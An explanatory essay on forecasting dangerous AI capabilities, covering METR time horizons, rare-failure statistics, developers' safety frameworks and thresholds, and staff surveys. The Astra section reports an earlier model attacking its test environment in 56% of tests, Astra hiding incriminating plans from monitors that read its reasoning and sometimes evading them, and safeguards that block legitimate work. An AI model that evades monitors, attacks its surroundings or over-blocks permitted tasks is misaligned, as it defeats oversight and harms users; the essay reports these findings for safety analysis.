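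In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He adds that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. He is right about the overestimate, but OpenAI's figures on growth are less comforting. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks in the two months were comparable, the length of tasks that agents completed at a given modest success rate more than doubled in seven months.

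The best measure to extrapolate from depends on the risk. A break-in to a computer network either works or it doesn't, so a hacking model can check its own progress much as it does in a test. AISI's tests may therefore be a fair guide to that risk, although its simulated networks have no active defenders. It is harder to check whether a research direction is promising, so a forecast of automated research based only on coding tests would probably lead to a premature warning.

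### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time can change when developers change how they train models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and AISI starts its own trend there. Anyone who kept using the seven-month average would have expected four doublings to take 28 months, but at the 4.2-month doubling time since then, they take about 17.

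AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on the company's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

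If growth keeps accelerating, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 8 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before it. Four doublings then take 8 + 6.4 + 5.1 + 4.1, or about 24 months, instead of 32 at a steady 8-month pace. A developer that needs two years to respond would have just enough time, with no margin for delays in testing.

Some changes in capability are too abrupt for a smooth curve to capture. Developers release models one at a time, and a new one may cover two or three doublings at once. AISI found that a jump can also occur between checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved at different points in its training. It tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before. A result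 from an early checkpoint can therefore be out of date before the model is released to the public.

Growth could also slow down, in which case the formula would warn too early. Past results can't settle how long the trend will last. METR has seen no sign of slowing in its data, but it points out that a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early part, and that small differences in the data give very different estimates of where it would level off.

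### What the EU's code asks developers to forecast

Some developers have nonetheless promised to make such forecasts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and asks developers who sign it to define risk tiers.

Under Measure 1.1 of that chapter, a developer's safety framework must also estimate when the company reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys and combined forecasts, such as expert panels' forecasts of time horizons, and on estimates made with other developers. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

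The lead-time formula gives one way to do this. Suppose staff think that the next tier begins at 8 to 32 times the present level, which is three to five doublings, and that each doubling takes four to eight months. The next tier could then be reached in 12 to 40 months. Although this range is wide, managers can conclude from it that safeguards which take 18 months to build should already be under way.

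The duty is useful mainly because it makes staff write down a date and their reasons before the result is known, so others can later compare the forecast with what happened. Its usefulness also depends on how often staff revise the forecast. The Code calls for a review of the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think it is no longer adequate. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% in three months. A developer that waited for the annual review could spend most of a year working from a date its own staff no longer believed.

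### What clean tests leave possible

For rare failures, the question is how much a run of good results proves. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of uses, and staff test it on *n* uses chosen at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible is the one at which such luck would happen only 5% of the time:

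(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is very close to *e*^(−*np*). Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so that

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a developer runs *n* tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 30,000 failures over 100 million uses.

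The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But a failure rate far below that limit can still do harm, and the test can miss it. If the model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet 100 million uses would produce about 1,000. These would matter little if they were wrong answers about opening hours, but could lead to deaths if they were bad replies to people in mental distress, whom developers now count among their users.

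More testing lowers the limit slowly. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, staff would need about 300 million clean tests, and they would have to recognise every failure. If the program that marks the answers catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and the 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 60,000 failures in 100 million uses.

A gradual release gives some notice of failures that testing missed. If a model fails once in a million uses, a trial with 10,000 uses a day will produce about one failure every 100 days. At 100 million uses a day, the model will fail about 100 times a day. A company that expands from the trial to full release within a month will probably see no failures before it starts getting 100 a day.

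The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Testers who ask ten thousand polite questions in English learn little about how the model responds to threats or to requests in Zulu.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The rule of three counts only passes and failures, and ignores how close the model came to failing. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, uses that information. A model's answer to the same query can vary from one attempt to the next, so each query has a probability of producing a given harmful output, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. This is practically zero for most queries, and at large scale much of the danger comes from the few queries where it is highest.

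Staff can measure these probabilities even when no harmful answer has appeared. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so staff can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful passage. For a broader kind of behaviour, they can run the same query many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues select the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the values near the top. If the theory holds, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the selected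 queries and extend it to fractions too small to observe in the sample, such as one query in a million.

For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the tenth riskiest has 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸). The riskiest query represents the top thousandth of all queries by risk, and the tenth riskiest represents the top hundredth. Moving from the top hundredth to the top thousandth therefore reduces the size of the exponent from 8 to 6. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies the exponent by three-quarters.

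| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 100 million | 1.4 | 1 in 27 |

The model would almost certainly have given no harmful answer in the small test. In wide use, somebody would probably send a query that produces a harmful answer about 4% of the time, and anyone who repeated that query a few dozen times would be likely to get one. A developer who sees this forecast before release can strengthen the model's refusals or add a filter.

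Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. They found that the method could predict the emergence of such behaviours across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

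A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can separate a risk of 1 in a million from one of 1 in 100, but it can't reliably separate 1 in 50 from 1 in 200. The last row of the invented table also goes further than the published evidence, since it extrapolates from 1,000 queries to 100 million, a factor of 100,000. To extrapolate by no more than a factor of a thousand, a developer expecting 100 million queries would have to test at least 100,000.

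The method assumes that later queries will resemble those in the sample, and that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. Neither assumption is safe when someone is trying to make the model fail. An attacker refines phrasings that nearly worked, and so reaches the most dangerous queries much sooner than ordinary users would. A popular new use can also bring in queries unlike those in the sample. Retraining the model changes the probabilities, so staff then have to measure them again.

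## How do developers' warning tests and thresholds work?

Forecasts of dangerous abilities can be wrong by years, so developers also test each new model for signs that it is approaching one. They set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Ideally, they also set an alert threshold, a lower test score that a model should reach first, so that staff have time to prepare.

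### From a threat to a test

Developers first choose which abilities to watch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets five conditions for this choice. The ability must have a plausible route to the harm, and staff must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be very large, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, OpenAI tracked three areas on this basis: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which did not meet the conditions.

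Staff then choose tests. They can't have someone make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they test substitute tasks. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and include questions on how to fix failed laboratory procedures. Automated tests run on every model the policy covers. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand to show that the model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal committee can then order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside specialists.

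The score should reflect the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers try to draw out its full abilities, which they call elicitation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best software available for running it. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

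### How far below the danger level?

Suppose staff believe that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80% on some test. Scores rise by 5 points a month, staff test every three months, and they need one month to put safeguards in place. An attacker with better prompts and tools than the testers could add 15 points. The alert then has to be at

danger score − growth between tests − growth during the response − gain from better elicitation

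which is 80 − 15 − 5 − 15, or 45%.

If the alert is set at 45%, a model that scores just under that doesn't trigger it, although an attacker could already get almost 60% out of the model. By the next test, three months later, an attacker could get almost 75% out of the latest version. The safeguards are ready a month after that, just in time, when the figure is almost 80%. An alert at 70% would fail even if staff tested every day, because a model could score 69% without triggering it while an attacker got 84%.

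| Change to the example | Where the alert must be |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Tests every six months | 30% |
| Better elicitation would add 30 points | 30% |
| Scores rise by 10 points a month | 25% |

Harmless models may already score 25%, in which case an alert set there would always be on. A developer can set the alert higher by testing more often, drawing out more of a model's abilities in tests, or keeping safeguards ready. The example also assumes that scores rise steadily and that staff know the score at which a model becomes dangerous, and neither is usually true.

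Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a fixed margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If staff test after every fourfold increase, that buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 to cover better elicitation and the response. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting a model reason in steps or keeping the best of several attempts.

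In October 2024, Anthropic removed the fixed buffer. It also lengthened the interval for one kind of test from three months to six, because teams had been rushing. The longer interval probably made the tests better, but by the arithmetic above it also required a lower alert threshold, and Anthropic no longer specified one.

### The three frameworks

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a framework that connects test results to safeguards. The frameworks differ most in how much they specify in advance.

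| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels** | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | High and Critical | Four capability thresholds |
| **Evidence** | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment | Automated tests with preset scores, then expert studies if needed | Tests and other evidence, brought together in a written argument |
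| **Who decides** | Internal reviewers | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **What follows** | A plan for security and for safeguards on use | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Planned safeguards, with a promise of delay only in certain situations |

Google DeepMind's framework is the closest to the procedure described above. Google DeepMind (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. Version 2.0 attached an "alert threshold" to these tests. It also set two levels for instrumental reasoning, roughly a model's ability to scheme towards a goal. A model reaches the first when the ability appears and the second when automated monitoring is no longer enough to contain it, so the second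 level depends on the monitoring as well as on the model.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. By then, the company had made its early-warning tests part of a wider review. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this review ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the new tracked levels but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

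OpenAI defines its levels by what a model would let someone do. In biology, a model is High if it gives a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process itself through connected equipment. In all three areas, OpenAI's rule at the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those would be. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor.

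Anthropic relies on argument more than the other developers do. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research. It does not say in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks.

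Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a danger that nobody has seen. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, revised it in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic runs from below a doubling to above it, although the range and the threshold are based on slightly different measures of speed.

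### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic committed in its policy not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with narrower promises. In two situations, Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that could automate its research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this commitment lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. In other situations, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing.

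Anthropic's reason is that risk depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* sides with Anthropic on balance, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

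The change mostly weakens early warning. Under the old policy, a researcher who showed that a model had crossed a threshold could point to a rule about what had to happen next. The new promises depend on evidence about rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the promises apply. It also dropped the pledge even though, by its own account, no careful developer had yet had to stop while others went ahead. The risk reports are a partial replacement. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must both approve the report.

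### Pairing each warning with a safeguard

A threshold is of little use if nobody has decided how good the safeguards must be once a model reaches it. In 2025, Campos and colleagues proposed a remedy based on practice in nuclear power, aviation and banking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains the scheme, which joins two measurements:

- A **key risk indicator** is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of laboratory knowledge.
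- A **key control indicator** is a measurable sign that a safeguard works, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter stops.

If the first reaches its threshold, the second must reach its own. If it can't, the developer pauses development or deployment until it can.

The two numbers have to come from a risk tolerance, which is the most harm that the developer is prepared to accept. Suppose that, at a certain test score, analysts expect a model without safeguards to contribute to one successful attack every ten years, and the developer will tolerate one in a thousand years. The safeguards must then prevent 99% of attacks. If a higher score means one attack a year, they must prevent 99.9%. (These figures are invented, and producing real ones would need the kind of risk model that is still mostly guesswork outside cybersecurity.)

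Even a rough test and threshold would make a developer's decisions easier to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyber-attacks, up from 59% for the previous model. That is a clear improvement, but outsiders can't tell whether it is enough without a required figure published beforehand.

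### A rating of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, used the same proposal to rate the frameworks of twelve developers. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how the developer identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. They published a quotation and a reason with each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most developers could improve a great deal by copying others, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median of 20% compared with 75% for the best existing practices combined. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the best existing practices combined would score only 39%.

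Several of the low scores are directly relevant to early warning. Most developers scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also left themselves room to decide later, for example by saying they "may consider" a pause.

The scores measure only what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The raters judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and one of them was Campos, whose proposal supplied the standard. The results also predate the 2026 editions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. The scores still matter because governments have begun to rely on these frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which also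 gives developers a reason to commit to less.

### When tests stop ruling danger out

Tests of dangerous abilities are usually easier than the real tasks, so failing one is stronger evidence than passing it. A model that can't answer questions about growing a virus almost certainly can't guide a beginner through the work. If it answers them all, it may or may not be able to, because the questions leave out much of what goes wrong in a laboratory. A test is saturated when models do this well on it, and developers can then no longer use it to rule out the dangerous ability.

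Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test that staff built from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is a more worrying ability than the one the test was meant to measure. A replacement test of this kind is useful only until a later model masters it.

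For some thresholds, developers have no harder test to turn to. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like, including surveys of its staff. Anthropic still chose to write a report on the model's sabotage risk, as if its conclusion might be wrong.

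Developers have therefore changed what counts as a reason to act. Originally they treated a model as acceptable until a test showed that it was dangerous. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic instead required staff to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. If they can't, the stronger safeguards apply, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which include filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security around the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, also without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's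 *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes taking the same approach a step earlier, by planning as though each new model could turn out to be High.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best-documented case of a precautionary rating that further evidence later confirmed. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion.

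OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model wherever it was used as an agent. It also held back some larger training runs, partly because of the Hugging Face breach in July, which did not involve Astra. Over the following weeks, specialists tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later it released the model but restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

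Staff took the first step impressively fast, before they had proof, and the proof came later. What followed is harder to judge. OpenAI's own rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but it paused only some of the work. This is consistent with the rule only if the controls it announced on 7 August counted as those safeguards, and OpenAI itself was the judge of whether they did. In 2025 it had also expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a plan.

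The safeguards had mixed results. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. The previous model tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, a precautionary rating led OpenAI to rely more on monitoring, and Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

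### The case for and against precautionary ratings

The first argument for acting on "cannot rule out" is that proof takes weeks or months, and a developer that releases a model in the meantime can't undo what people have already done with it. It can always remove a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary. Tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do, since attackers may elicit more than testers did. Finally, acting early gives developers practice with safeguards. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened its protections with each launch after that, so it had existing safeguards to build on when Astra reached Critical seven months later.

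Safeguards can also slow research and block legitimate work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, and it described great cost and delay to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Restrictions on cyber abilities also hold back defenders. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which is available only to vetted customers, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

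A more basic objection is that a "cannot rule out" rating may never be lifted. As tests saturate, developers will be able to rule out fewer dangers, and a rating that applies to every new model is no longer useful as a warning. The problem is smaller in cybersecurity, because specialists can test whether a model can break into a real browser. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for a biological weapon, so the precautionary ratings of 2025 could stay in force for years without anyone learning whether they were right. A developer can reduce this problem by stating, when it issues such a rating, what evidence would lift it and when staff will review it.

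## Can the staff who work with a model judge what it can do?

When tests can no longer rule out a danger, a developer can ask the staff who use the model every day. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

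### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Opus 4.6, describes a survey in which Anthropic asked technical staff whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume that colleagues would improve the model's tools and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model take actions and keep track of a long task.

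| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who had not chosen "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their optimism. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or grew more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly.

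The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered every probability from 0% to 49%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance of the model replacing a junior colleague by May at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic would have had a unanimous result.

The employees' comments are more informative than the count. They said the model lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions, was slow to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. It couldn't manage a week of loosely defined work by itself. With some human help, however, it sometimes took less than a day to finish a task that would take an entry-level researcher a week.

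### METR's objections

Anthropic used the survey again in its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, as part of a broader argument that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". The company reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that AI research is a reasonable early proxy for other fields. METR reviewed this part of the report in the spring, with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished evidence.

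METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the answer options as a significant problem, because a range of 0% to 50% is far too wide to support a claim of very low risk. METR also doubts that employees could answer such a question accurately. It is especially sceptical that they could judge the most a model could do with better tools when they had not used it for long.

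METR considered three other faults minor, the first of which was the wording. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the safety level above the one Anthropic was applying, and staff read in its opening line that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which an employee could easily have read as a hint.

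METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Suppose, for example, that 4 of 16 employees think replacement is likely, 12 think it unlikely, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people then answer "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company questions only those six, it corrects the three mistakes but misses the person who meant "likely" and ticked "unlikely", so it reports three "likely" answers when the true number is four. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

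The third minor fault was the small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all had said "unlikely", up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. In the first round of answers, 5 of the 16 disagreed, which is compatible with anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of the staff disagreeing.

In its original review, summarised in May (METR, 2026), METR counted the missing answer as a significant issue because Anthropic had presented it as a "no". METR dropped the issue from the updated version on the understanding that Anthropic would correct its text.

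METR's objection to the argument as a whole was that Anthropic had looked for full automation, but AI progress could speed up dramatically before that. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, the danger Anthropic describes could already be present. A better survey would not have answered this objection, because an employee could truthfully say that the model can't replace a junior colleague even if research at the company had become much faster.

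### Why METR still agreed

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original document. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic was probably right not to raise an alarm, but it had weak grounds for that judgement. The outside evidence is of limited use for early warning because it came after months of public use, so Anthropic did not have it when deciding whether to release the model. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use may never have such evidence.

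METR recommended adding a lower answer option, such as "very unlikely" (under 1%), or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and details of how long each respondent had used the model and what access they had. Finally, it asked Anthropic to publish measures that might change before respondents' opinions do, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of research.

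Anthropic had admitted much of the uncertainty, and its system card said it was highly likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future. In one test, Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster with experimental scaffolding, more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard set-up. The employees had therefore been judging a model whose abilities depended heavily on tools that most of them had probably not tried.

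The company also had a reason to prefer employees' experience to another set of fixed tasks, because the danger lies in what happens to real research. But it did not decide in advance how many "likely" answers would count as a warning. It said only that it would expect many, across most kinds of work, if a model had crossed the threshold. That may be a fair test of whether a model has crossed it, but it is a poor way to detect that one is about to. The first sign would probably be a few people in one team saying that the model can already do the job, as two of the 16 did at first. Those two seem to have misunderstood the question, but a company that expects such answers to be mistaken may also dismiss the first correct ones.

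### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

METR's doubts about the survey came partly from its own experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on established software projects they had known for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one and compared how long the work took. When AI was allowed, most programmers used a popular code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

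| | Average time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| What the programmers predicted | 76 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 minutes |
| What the researchers measured | 119 minutes |

AI slowed these programmers down by 19%, but after months of using it they still thought it had made them faster.

The slowdown itself may not apply to many other people. The participants knew their projects extremely well, so an AI tool had less to add. The range of uncertainty was also wide, from 2% to 39% slower. The tools have improved since then. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers 4% faster, though both ranges of uncertainty included a slowdown of up to 9%.

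METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Lowering the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

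Since the second experiment, METR now thinks it likely that AI speeds programmers up, but it still warns that their own estimates can be quite unreliable. The programmers studied in 2025 overrated AI. This does not show which way Anthropic's survey was biased, because METR worried that the survey's wording would lead employees to underrate AI. The two errors might partly cancel, but nobody has measured either of them in Anthropic's staff.

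### Speed and value

Some of the confusion comes from the question, because saving time on a task does not necessarily mean producing more of value. METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, illustrates this with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but without AI the researcher might never have built it.

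Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling* reports that the median respondent to METR's survey claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. About 2% of the people METR wrote to replied, so the survey may have over-represented enthusiasts.

Estimates based on records of the work can also be too high. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates from seven employees' sessions with a coding agent that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR's analyst treats these figures as a rough upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. The sessions cover only tasks people chose to use AI for.

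### The fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview

In the Opus 4.6 survey, employees estimated their own productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, doubted that this meant what it appeared to mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of a fourfold gain:

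- **Faster people.** AI is worth as much to the company as having everyone work at four times the speed, in meetings and in thought as well as in coding.
- **More people.** AI is worth as much as having four times the staff, which is much less useful, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.
- **The same work without AI.** Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long by hand.

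A person can honestly report a large gain of the third kind when the gain of the first kind is much smaller. Suppose an engineer uses AI to do in 40 hours what would have taken 160 hours without it, but 100 of those 160 hours would have gone on charts and side projects that nobody would have done by hand. The important work would have taken the other 60. The engineer can call this a fourfold gain, but AI has made the important work only about 1.5 times as fast. Redwood's own estimate of the first kind of gain at Anthropic, made with low confidence, was about 1.55 times.

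The distinction matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole. Redwood estimates this speed with a simple model. Faster staff still have to share the same computers for their experiments, so research speeds up by less than people do. Research in turn accounts for only about two-thirds of AI progress, and the rest comes from using more computing power in training. If staff become *L* times as fast, progress becomes

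⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

times as fast. A true fourfold gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast, and a gain of 1.55 would make it about 1.2 times as fast. Progress would double when staff became about 5.3 times as fast.

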